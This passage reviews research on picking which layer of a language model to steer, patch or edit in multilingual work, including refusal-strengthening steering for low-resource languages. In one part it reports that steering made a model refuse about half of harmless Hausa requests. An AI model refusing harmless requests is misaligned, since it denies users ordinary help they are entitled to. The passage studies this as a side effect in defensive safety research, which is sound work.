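An intervention can also shift the hidden states of the English examples in a prompt towards the language of the question. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models six worked examples in English and a question in another language. They then took the average difference between the hidden states for that language and for English, and added it at one layer, usually to the hidden states of the examples.

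They tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the best for each language using separate validation questions. Layer 5 was best most often for maths, and layer 10 was best for 11 of 14 languages in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both come before layer 14, where Yang and colleagues found the strongest grouping by meaning. An early edit may suit this method because the question's tokens can attend to the examples at every layer after the edit.

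MGSM accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. Across three repetitions with different examples, the average gain was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.8. Kirtane and Huang also put other vectors of the same length through the same search:

| Vector added | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Random | 62.4% |
| Most distant language | 62.1% |
| Closest other language | 63.6% |
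| Question's own language | 65.9% |

A random vector with well-chosen settings therefore added 1.4 points, more than Zhao and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B. The other 3.4 points seem to depend on using the right language. This is better evidence of a real effect than in the other studies, although it concerns a different problem. The examples contain English reasoning whatever the language of the question, and Kirtane and Huang score only the final answer. Their method helps a model learn from English examples, but it may not help the model explain its solution in Bengali.

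### Layer 6 and the last layer

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* selects the three sparse autoencoder features that differ most between the target language and the average of the others, and adds the resulting vector to the last token of the prompt. In Gemma-3-12B, this raised average accuracy by 13.9 points at layer 6 and 13.4 points at the last layer on validation questions from XCOPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. The difference is four or five answers out of 900, which seems to suggest that depth hardly matters. The paper uses the last layer because the same rule then works for models of any depth. On new questions, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8%.

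However, an edit at the last layer can't improve the model's understanding of a question. The researchers compare the scores of two answer labels and take the higher one. Let w be the difference between the two labels' output vectors, including the fixed weights of the final rescaling. The model picks the first label if

w·h + α(w·v) > 0

The final rescaling also divides by the length of the hidden state, but that doesn't change the sign. Within a language, α and v are the same for every question, so the edit adds the same number each time and only shifts the threshold between the two labels.

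The gain must therefore come from correcting a bias towards one label. The unedited score of 54.5% fits this explanation, since a model that nearly always picks the same label would score about 50%, the same as guessing. The hidden state already contained the information needed for many of the right answers, and any other vector that shifted the threshold by the same amount would have worked just as well.

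An edit at layer 6 could do more, because 41 layers still process the result. But it gained only half a point more than shifting the threshold did, so it may largely have corrected the same bias. The researchers could test this by adjusting the threshold directly for each language and then checking whether steering at layer 6 still helps.

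## Can the best-aligned layer still be the wrong one?

Every layer-selection rule relies on measurements of hidden states to predict where an intervention will work. Even accurate measurements can lead to the wrong layer. Later layers may not use the information that was measured, or the intervention may be too weak or too strong at the chosen depth. Some languages may differ from the average, and the hidden states may change once the model starts generating its answer.

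### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The best-known warning comes from work on editing facts in English. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name to spoil the answer, then copied in the outputs of a few neighbouring layers from a noise-free run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They also used an existing method, ROME, to edit one layer's weights so that the model would give a false answer.

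If editing works best where the model stores the fact, tracing results should correlate with editing success. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more predictive on other tasks and with other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing.

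Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. But intervening on too few layers can also fail. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in maths, reports that several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so if an intervention misses some of them, those layers compensate. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of intervening on a single layer, chosen because classifiers performed well on it, faded within a few layers, while the effect of intervening on a range of layers reached the output.

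For steering, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the layer where a classifier best recognised an emotion with the layer where adding that emotion's direction most changed the model's text. They scaled each push to the length of the hidden state. Layers are numbered from 0:

| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
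|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The paper calls it a mistake to choose a layer by classifier accuracy. That seems too strong, since the correlations between accuracy and steering performance are all positive. In Qwen, the classifier is most accurate at the last layer, where no later layer can process the intervention. MiniCPM barely responded even to steering four layers at once, so the layer that appeared best for steering may have ranked first because of noise.

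They also propose that steering needs both readable information and enough remaining layers:

effect at layer ℓ ∝ max(0, p_ℓ − θ) · max(0, L − ℓ − τ)

Here p_ℓ is the classifier's accuracy, L is the last layer's number, θ is the minimum accuracy, and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers. With θ and τ fitted to each model, the predicted peak was exact for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. Two adjustable numbers can easily match a single peak, so the results for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak evidence.

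Locating layers by measurement can help in choosing where to intervene. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a classifier's accuracy at each layer had a correlation of 0.64 with the benefit of steering there in a test on the speech model HuBERT, and the two peaked at layers 13 and 12. In one test on another speech model, Whisper, they were unrelated and peaked at layers 9 and 23. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that training only the layers it had located as causes of an agent's failures worked nearly as well in Qwen as training without that restriction, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. That comparison didn't include another block of layers of the same size, so it doesn't show that choosing those particular layers mattered.

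None of these experiments measured similarity between languages, but the same gap exists for language. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) removed the direction that best separated Chinese from English, one layer at a time, while Qwen 3.5-2B was answering in Chinese. Removing it in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%, while removing it at the last layer cut the share to 18%. Yet adding a direction towards English at layer 18 of 24 removed nearly all the Chinese, so a layer where removing a direction has little effect can still be a good place to add one.

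### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides the most direct multilingual example. It examines why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training data, using Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. At each layer, Kompella and Mahajan subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, separately in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

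At layer 11 (counting from 0), these harm directions were almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. A classifier could identify the language only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 17% by guessing. Someone choosing layers by similarity would pick this part of the model.

But the change that produces the refusal happens later and in another direction. Kompella and Mahajan measured it as the difference between the average states for refused and answered requests, at the point where the model gives its verdict. Its cosine with the harm direction was at most 0.10 at any layer, and its length grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Sarvam also sends each token through a few of its many small networks, called experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between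 the experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18. The model therefore seems to recognise harm in a way that is shared across languages but to produce refusals in a more language-specific way.

The two directions can still be causally linked, because later layers can read a signal in one direction and write the result in another. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during generation, the model refused many harmful requests that it had previously answered:

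| Layer where they added the direction | Newly refused harmful requests |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

(In a separate test at layer 10, the figure was 65%, and the model also refused 4% of harmless requests.) Similarity between languages therefore points to roughly the right region, but the effect is already falling at layer 11, and intervening a few layers earlier would have worked better.

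### How a fixed strength can create a best layer

The Sarvam sweep used the same multiplier at every layer, which could account for part of the drop, since hidden states usually get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that hidden states in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, grow by an average of about 4.5% per layer, or nearly eightfold over 47 layers. They suggest that the model can't easily cancel old information, so it makes new information slightly larger to outweigh it. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the hidden state.

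Suppose a 32-layer model has hidden states of length 10 × 1.045^ℓ at layer ℓ, and that depth makes no difference to steering. At every layer, the success rate rises steadily to 80% as the push grows to 20% of the state's length. It then falls steadily to zero at 40%, as the text becomes incoherent. Three fixed pushes give these success rates:

| Layer | Length of hidden state | Push of length 3 | Push of length 4 | Push of length 6 |
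|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.2 | 76% | 47% | 0% |
| 16 | 20.2 | 59% | 79% | 41% |
| 24 | 28.8 | 42% | 56% | 77% |
| 32 | 40.9 | 29% | 39% | 59% |

The best layer appears to be 8, 16 or 24, depending only on the length of the push. A researcher who tried only length 4 would find that a middle layer works best, and might take this as support for the alignment rule because alignment also tends to peak in the middle.

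Something similar may happen in real sweeps. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly they had to push individual SAE features to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 points. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of the features at layer 20 didn't produce that increase at any strength they tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. They think the deeper features affect the model but need a stronger push than any they tried.

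One remedy is to scale the push to the hidden state, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length one, so α = 0.2 means a push of 20% at every layer. In the example above, this scaling would give 80% at every layer, and the false peak would disappear. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends the same kind of scaling when comparing models, because hidden states also tend to be longer in larger models.

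However, a push of moderate size compared with the hidden state can still be large compared with the difference it is meant to reproduce. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), hidden states at layers 22 to 24 had lengths of about 244 to 391, while the difference between fearful and neutral examples had a length of 33 to 59. A push as long as the hidden state would have been about seven times as long as that difference.

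A push equal to 20% of the hidden state's size could be several times the gap between two languages' average hidden states at a well-aligned layer, but might be smaller than that gap near the output. Scaling the push by the hidden state and scaling it by the language gap can therefore lead to different choices of layer.

Depth still seems to matter when researchers vary the steering strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, using four strengths in each direction at nine candidate layers. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Such narrow ranges are hard to explain by strength alone. But Raj picked the nine candidates from a first scan that used only one strength in each direction, which may have excluded layers that needed stronger steering.

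### Languages hidden by the average

Suppose nine languages each have an alignment score of 0.9 at layer 14 and a tenth has 0.2. At layer 18, the nine score 0.8 and the tenth 0.7. The averages are 0.83 and 0.79, so a rule that picks the highest average selects layer 14, even though the tenth language is barely aligned there.

Yoruba may be such a language. When Lim and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. Languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, were the last to overlap and remained partly separate. Average steering scores can hide the same problem. In *CLaS-Bench*, the best method averaged 84.5 for Llama but scored above 90 in only 19 of the 32 languages.

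Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested whether a direction learned from English requests could make models refuse harmful requests in other languages. If the hidden state's value along that direction is below a chosen minimum, the method raises it to that minimum. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B at layer 12, with the direction taken from a single SAE feature. Distance from English is one minus the cosine between the average hidden states for harmful requests in English and in the other language.

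| Language | Distance from English | Refusals before steering | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.41 | 30% | +70 |
| Igala | 0.55 | 16% | +62 |
| Hausa | 0.60 | 22% | +53 |
| Arabic | 0.90 | 90% | −48 |
| Yoruba | 0.95 | 14% | +6 |
| Swahili | 0.95 | 46% | +20 |

The average change is +27 points, which hides the failure in Yoruba and the harm in Arabic.

Faruna concludes that transfer fails when the unsteered model refuses less than 15% or more than 60% of harmful requests. Results from the other models contradict the lower limit. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals rose by 35 points from 1% in Yoruba and by 49 points from 2% in Igala. In Llama-3.1-70B, they rose by 100 points in both languages, which is possible only from a starting rate of zero. The upper limit doesn't explain why Arabic got worse, because it got worse in Qwen too, where it started at 11%.

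Distance from English fits the table better. The three closest languages gained 53 to 70 points, while the other three gained at most 20. The closest three also gained the most in Qwen. This is another reason to check each language's own alignment, but six languages are too few to establish a rule, and Faruna chose the strength separately for each language. Arabic did much worse than Yoruba even though the two are similarly far from English, perhaps because Arabic started with more refusals and so could lose more.

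Some of the gains are also less useful than they look. Hausa's largest gain in Qwen was 51 points, but at that intervention strength the model also refused half of the harmless requests. In the smaller models, a manual check showed that most of the replies counted as refusals were expressions of uncertainty about the language. Because Faruna used one layer for all languages in each model, we don't know whether Arabic would have done better at another layer.

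*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) offers some support for checking languages individually. It links how well steering works in a language to how closely that language's steering direction matches the average direction of the others. Measuring this match requires a steering direction for each language, not just parallel sentences.

Even a separate similarity curve for each pair of languages can't predict how the two directions of steering will differ, because cosine similarity, CKA and the retrieval score are the same whichever language comes first. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-9B across layers and strengths, 82.5% of outputs switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. In Qwen 3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23, while the reverse worked over a much wider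 range of layers.

### From the prompt to the answer

Researchers usually measure alignment on complete sentences or at the end of a prompt, but many interventions have to work while the model generates an answer. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in Sarvam during a single pass, the logit lens at that layer showed a refusal word becoming about 5.5 times as probable. The effect shrank over the next few layers, and at the output the word was less probable than without the intervention. Yet adding the same direction at the same layer for every generated token produced the refusals described above, so a test on the prompt alone would have ruled out a layer that worked.

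Sarvam also writes out its reasoning before it answers. For prompts in Indian languages, 90 to 95% of the characters in this reasoning were in the English script. So comparing Hindi and English prompts reveals little about the text the model is processing for much of its response. This may be specific to reasoning models, and Kompella and Mahajan didn't test the role of generation in a second reasoning model.

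Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem because the model only has to pick an answer. Raj used such tests to choose layers and steering strengths, then kept the same settings for free writing, where another model scored each behaviour from 0 to 4. The flattery score still moved as intended. It was 1.35 with steering against flattery, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Steering in either direction raised the score for making things up from 1.86 to about 2.08. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51.

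One of the better arguments for using aligned layers comes from Lim and colleagues, who found that pushing hidden states towards English had the most effect in the middle layers of Gemma 2, where the languages overlapped most. But they changed hidden states only at the last token of the prompt and tested only multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for an answer of several paragraphs.

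Researchers can also measure alignment on answers, because a transformer computes the same hidden state for a token whether it generates the token or reads it in a supplied text, if the preceding tokens are the same. They can translate a question together with its answer, run both versions through the model, and compare the hidden states over the answer alone. The supplied answers should resemble what the model would write itself, including any reasoning in English.

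## How can a layer-selection rule be tested?

Recommending the best-aligned layer assumes three things: that models do better on questions whose hidden states resemble those of the English translation, that this resemblance causes the better answers, and that measuring it leads to a better layer than a simple default, such as the middle one. Each claim needs its own evidence. The third can be false even if the first two are true, because we can know that alignment matters in the middle layers without knowing which of a dozen middle layers to pick.

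### Comparing questions within a language

Kargaran and colleagues found that languages with high retrieval scores tend to have high accuracy. But a language with more training data probably has both, so comparing languages can't separate the effect of alignment from the other effects of more data. Ravisankar and colleagues instead compared questions within the same language, using three scores that are each 0 or 1 for a given question and layer.

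Take a short story with two possible endings. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between the hidden state for the English story with ending i and the one for the translated story with ending j. The basic score is called DALI (discriminative alignment index):

DALI = 1 if s₁₁ and s₂₂ are both greater than s₁₂ and s₂₁

The stricter DALIst also requires s₁₁ and s₂₂ to exceed both the cosine between the two English endings and the cosine between the two endings in the other language. The third score, MEXA_T, applies Kargaran and colleagues' retrieval test to the story without its endings.

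DALI is easier to pass than DALIst or MEXA_T. If the cosines were random, a story with two endings would pass DALI one time in 6, DALIst one time in 15 and, with 1,511 stories, MEXA_T one time in 3,021. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed DALI, but 64.9% passed DALIst.

Ravisankar and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered the translation correctly. For each of three alignment scores, they found the layer where the most questions passed and compared the two groups there. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did this for 11 combinations of language and test, covering reading comprehension, story endings, and causes and effects, which gave 33 comparisons. Alignment was higher for the questions solved in both languages in 30 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The instruction-tuned version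 and Aya-23-8B gave similar results.

If there were no link, we would expect about half of the differences to be positive and one or two to be significant, so the association is probably real. But the evidence is weaker than 30 out of 33 suggests, because the three scores use the same questions, and so do many of the languages. Lucky guesses could also be hiding a stronger link. Llama scored 57.6% on the Thai cause-and-effect questions, where guessing gives 50%, so many of its correct answers were luck.

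Poor translations could also produce the association on their own, since they would lower both alignment and accuracy. Comparing questions within a language doesn't remove this problem.

### Copying the English hidden state

To test for causation, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on the questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved only in English. They copied the hidden state of either the last or the second-to-last token from the English run into the other language's run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer became correct. All the questions were multiple-choice with the same Latin letters as labels, so the two prompts ended the same way.

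A copied state might contain only the letter of the right answer, so as a control they also copied the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter.

The most detailed results are for 148 Italian reading questions. Copying the second-to-last token's state from layers 0 to 13 changed few answers. At layer 14, copying it corrected 68.9% of the answers, compared with about 28% when the state came from the unrelated question, so about 41 points of the effect depended on the question's content. The 28% is close to the 25% expected if the unrelated state made the model pick one of the four letters at random. After layer 25, copying this token's state had much less effect, presumably because the answer was already determined.

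When the last token's state was copied, the share of corrected answers rose sharply at layer 16 and reached nearly 100% at the final layer. The near-100% figure means little, because copying the last token's final state amounts to copying the English answer.

These results are good evidence that the error in Italian is present by the middle layers and that a different hidden state there can correct it. They are weaker evidence that alignment is what matters, because the copied state contains whatever the model has computed from the English question, possibly including which option is right, and not just a more English-like version of the Italian. Copying the state also isn't practical, since anyone who has the English question can use the model's English answer. A steering vector can only add the same average shift for every question.

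A further test would be to copy the failing Italian state into the English run and see whether the English answer becomes wrong. Researchers could also move the Italian state only part of the way towards the English one and check whether accuracy rises steadily as alignment does.

### Checking that the probe works at all

Another common way to measure alignment is to train a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states) on one language and test it on another. A low score in the second language can mean that the languages are misaligned at that layer, or that the layer doesn't contain the property in a form that a probe can detect.

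Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, show how to tell the difference. They trained small eight-layer transformers on games of Othello, written as sequences of moves in invented languages. In the simplest case, each language has its own token for every move, so the same game can appear in several languages. To predict legal moves, the model has to keep track of the board, which it never sees. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white.

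These are the shares of squares that the probes got right in a model trained on two languages without any shared tokens:

| Layer | Probe tested in its own language | Probe tested in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 55.2% |
| 6 | 96.5% | 52.7% |
| 8 | 76.9% | 46.8% |

At layer 6, the probe works almost perfectly in its own language, so its failure in the other language indicates misalignment. At layer 0, before the model has processed the moves, the probe does badly in both languages, so its low score in the other language isn't evidence about alignment. The gap between the columns is smallest at layer 0, so a rule that picked the smallest gap would choose the least informative layer. A rule that picked the highest score in the other language would choose layer 2, where the model represents the board less clearly than at layer 6.

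A probe can also miss information that the languages share. In some models, a probe trained on one language and applied to another predicted a nearly perfect board, but with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues counted these cases as aligned because the hidden states contained the same information.

The same check applies to real languages. If a harm classifier trained on English requests fails on Swahili requests at some layer, researchers should train another on Swahili requests at that layer. If the Swahili-trained classifier also fails, poor alignment between the two languages may not be the cause.

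The Othello models also allow a cleaner test of what alignment causes. When two languages shared four tokens, the accuracy of probes trained on one language and tested on the other rose to 97%. Hua and colleagues then used probes to edit the board inside a model and checked whether its predicted moves fitted the new board. In aligned models, the average error was 2.68 with no edit, 0.20 with the other language's probe and 0.19 with the language's own. In unaligned models, editing with the other language's probe did not help, and the error was 2.75.

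Even in well-aligned models, fine-tuning on more games in one language made predictions in the other worse. It helped only when both languages also used the same tokens for the predicted moves. Alignment was therefore enough for an edit to the hidden state to carry over between languages, but not for a change to the weights. These are tiny models with fewer than 180 tokens per language, so larger models may behave differently. But a layer-selection rule that works for steering could fail for fine-tuning, so researchers need to test it on both.

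### A test of the rule itself

A sound test would have six steps:

1. Before trying any intervention, write down the measure, the sentences, the languages, any thresholds and the layer that the rule picks.
2. Intervene at every layer, and tune the strength or learning rate separately at each one on validation questions.
3. On new questions, compare the chosen layer with half depth, with a random layer and with the layer that did best in validation.
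4. Repeat this with languages and models that played no part in designing the rule.
5. Combine the intended effect and the damage in one score, also fixed in advance.
6. Report how far the chosen layer falls short of the best one, and the rank correlation between the measure and the results over all layers.

Testing the rule requires running the full sweep over layers that it is meant to avoid, but only on a few models. If the rule passes, other researchers can skip the sweep on their own models. The random-layer baseline needs no extra runs, because its expected score is the average over the sweep.

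Step 3 needs new questions because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck, as in the search for the best λ. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors on 250 questions, the top one would still score about 56 or 57%.

The most important comparison is between the rule's layer and the layer at half depth, and it is informative only in models where the two differ. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rule used by Yang and colleagues picks layer 14, two layers from half depth. In Qwen3-32B, it picks layer 42 while half depth is layer 32, so a comparison there would be much more informative. Testing more models also helps, because if the rule and half depth were equally good, the rule would win in both of two models 25% of the time, but in all of five models only about 3% of the time.

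The rank correlation needs care because the first and last layers usually do badly whatever the method. Imagine a model with nine layers:

- From best to worst for the intervention: 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 8, 1, 9.
- From most to least aligned: 6, 5, 7, 4, 8, 3, 9, 2, 1.

The rank correlation is 0.75 over all nine layers but −0.5 over layers 4 to 6, where the choice is difficult. Researchers should therefore also report the correlation for the middle layers alone, and check whether alignment predicts the results better than a layer's distance from the middle does.

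A rule may also be useful for drawing up a shortlist. A fair test compares the shortlist with the same number of evenly spaced layers. For example, if the rule selects three layers, they should do better than the layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth.

### How the published tests compare

The balance rule from *Multilingual Steering by Design* does well on the first step, because the researchers compute it without looking at any steering results and use the same threshold of 0.5 for both models. But they tested only five layers per model, and the rule had named two of those five in each. Two layers picked at random from five would include the best one 40% of the time, and this would happen in both models 16% of the time, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence. If they had tested every layer, the rule's three layers in Llama and two in Gemma would have included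 the best layer in both models by luck about 0.4% of the time.

The result also depends on which of the six scores is used, three for translation and three for summaries. Of the five layers tested in Gemma, layer 14, which the rule had selected, was best on all six scores. In Llama, a layer the rule had selected was best on four of the six. Layer 19 was best for overlap with the reference translation, and layer 6 was best for producing summaries in the right language. Without a combined score chosen in advance, a reader can count the Llama result as either a success or a partial failure.

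Testing the rule against steering at half depth would have told us little in Llama, where half depth is layer 16, right next to the selected region. The test would be more informative in Gemma, where half depth is layer 21, between the rule's two picks of 14 and 23. Linear interpolation between the results at those two picks suggests that steering at layer 21 would produce the right language in about 31% of translations, compared with an average of 39% for the picks. The rule may therefore beat half depth in Gemma, but this still needs to be tested by experiment.

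For MUTE, the unlearning method, Li and colleagues published enough results to try a combined score. Let E be the share of the chemistry accuracy that unlearning removed, and K the share of the history and law accuracy that it kept. Their harmonic mean is high only if both are high:

score = 2EK / (E + K)

Applied to the results for RMU, their main unlearning algorithm, averaged over languages and multiplied by 100, it gives:

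| Model | MUTE's layer | Tested layer nearest half depth | Best tested layer | Average of tested layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 (layer 9) | 98 (layer 16) | 98 (layer 16) | 67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 (layer 19) | 49 (layer 15) | 87 (layer 12) | 59 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 90 (layer 5) | 68 (layer 15) | 90 (layer 5) | 66 |

MUTE's layer scored better than the average tested layer in all three models, and better than the layer nearest half depth in two. These results favour the rule more than the Llama results alone do. But half depth in Qwen is layer 14, between a layer that scored 87 and one that scored 49, so that comparison is inconclusive. BLOOM's accuracy on history and law was so low to begin with that its score depends on a few percentage points. The rule picked the best tested layer in only one of the three models, and picking a tested layer at random in each would find the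 best layer in at least one model 52% of the time.

The comparison probably also favours MUTE because Li and colleagues tuned the training settings at its chosen layer and reused them at the other layers. Layer 15 in Qwen may have needed different settings, which might explain why the score falls from 87 at layer 12 to 49 at layer 15 and then rises to 74 at layer 19. Li and colleagues also chose the layer using the same exam questions they used for training and testing, so the choice may not generalise to new questions.

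For LASA, the safety method, Yang and colleagues tested only layer 14 of Llama and four layers near the ends. Picking one of these five at random would find the best of them 20% of the time. Much of the testing of the other middle layers would be easy to add. LASA's classifier has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and one pass through the model provides the hidden states for every layer. Researchers could train a classifier at each of the 32 layers and compare their accuracy on languages left out of the training. Only the later step, in which the model learns to act on the classifier's output, would still take a lot of compute. Using other training methods in that step raised the share of successful attacks on Llama from 2.8% to between 2.9% and 4.0%. If layer 14 beats its neighbours by less than a percentage point, the choice among them matters no more than the choice of training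 method.

### Different choices for the same model

Several methods have chosen layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32:

| Source | Version | Aim | How they chose | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Base | Remove knowledge in every language | CKA and LRDS | 8–23, mainly using 9 | 25–72%, mainly 28% |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Recognise harmful requests in every language | Silhouette scores | 14 | 44% |
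| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Base | Switch the output language | Balance rule | 13–15 | 41–47% |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Instruction-tuned | Switch the output language | Search | 20 | 63% |
| *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* | Base | Switch the output language | Search | 21 or 27 | 66% or 84% |

Different aims explain some of this spread. Li and colleagues chose an early layer in their region so that the disruption would pass through many later layers, which isn't necessary for a classifier that only reads the hidden state. The layers found to be best for switching the output language were later than those used by either method meant to work in every language.

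But different aims can't explain all of the spread, because the last three rows have the same aim and still range from layer 13 to layer 27. The experiments in those rows differ in how they change the hidden state, how strongly they change it and how they score the result. *CLaS-Bench* also found that early layers worked nearly as well as layer 20 at a suitable strength, so part of the spread may come from choosing a single best layer when several are almost equally good.

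Yang and colleagues' rule and the balance rule serve different aims but select almost the same depth. If each aim had its own best depth and both rules had found it, we would expect the selected depths to differ. Layers 13 to 15 may suit both aims, or both measures may respond to the same change in the middle of the model, whether or not it marks the best place to intervene. Both choices also fall within MUTE's region, but that means little because the region covers half the model.

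The table also mixes two versions of the model, and the studies used different sentences and languages. A researcher could remove those differences by computing all three measures on both versions with the same parallel sentences. That would require no interventions and would show whether the rules conflict for Llama or were measuring different things.
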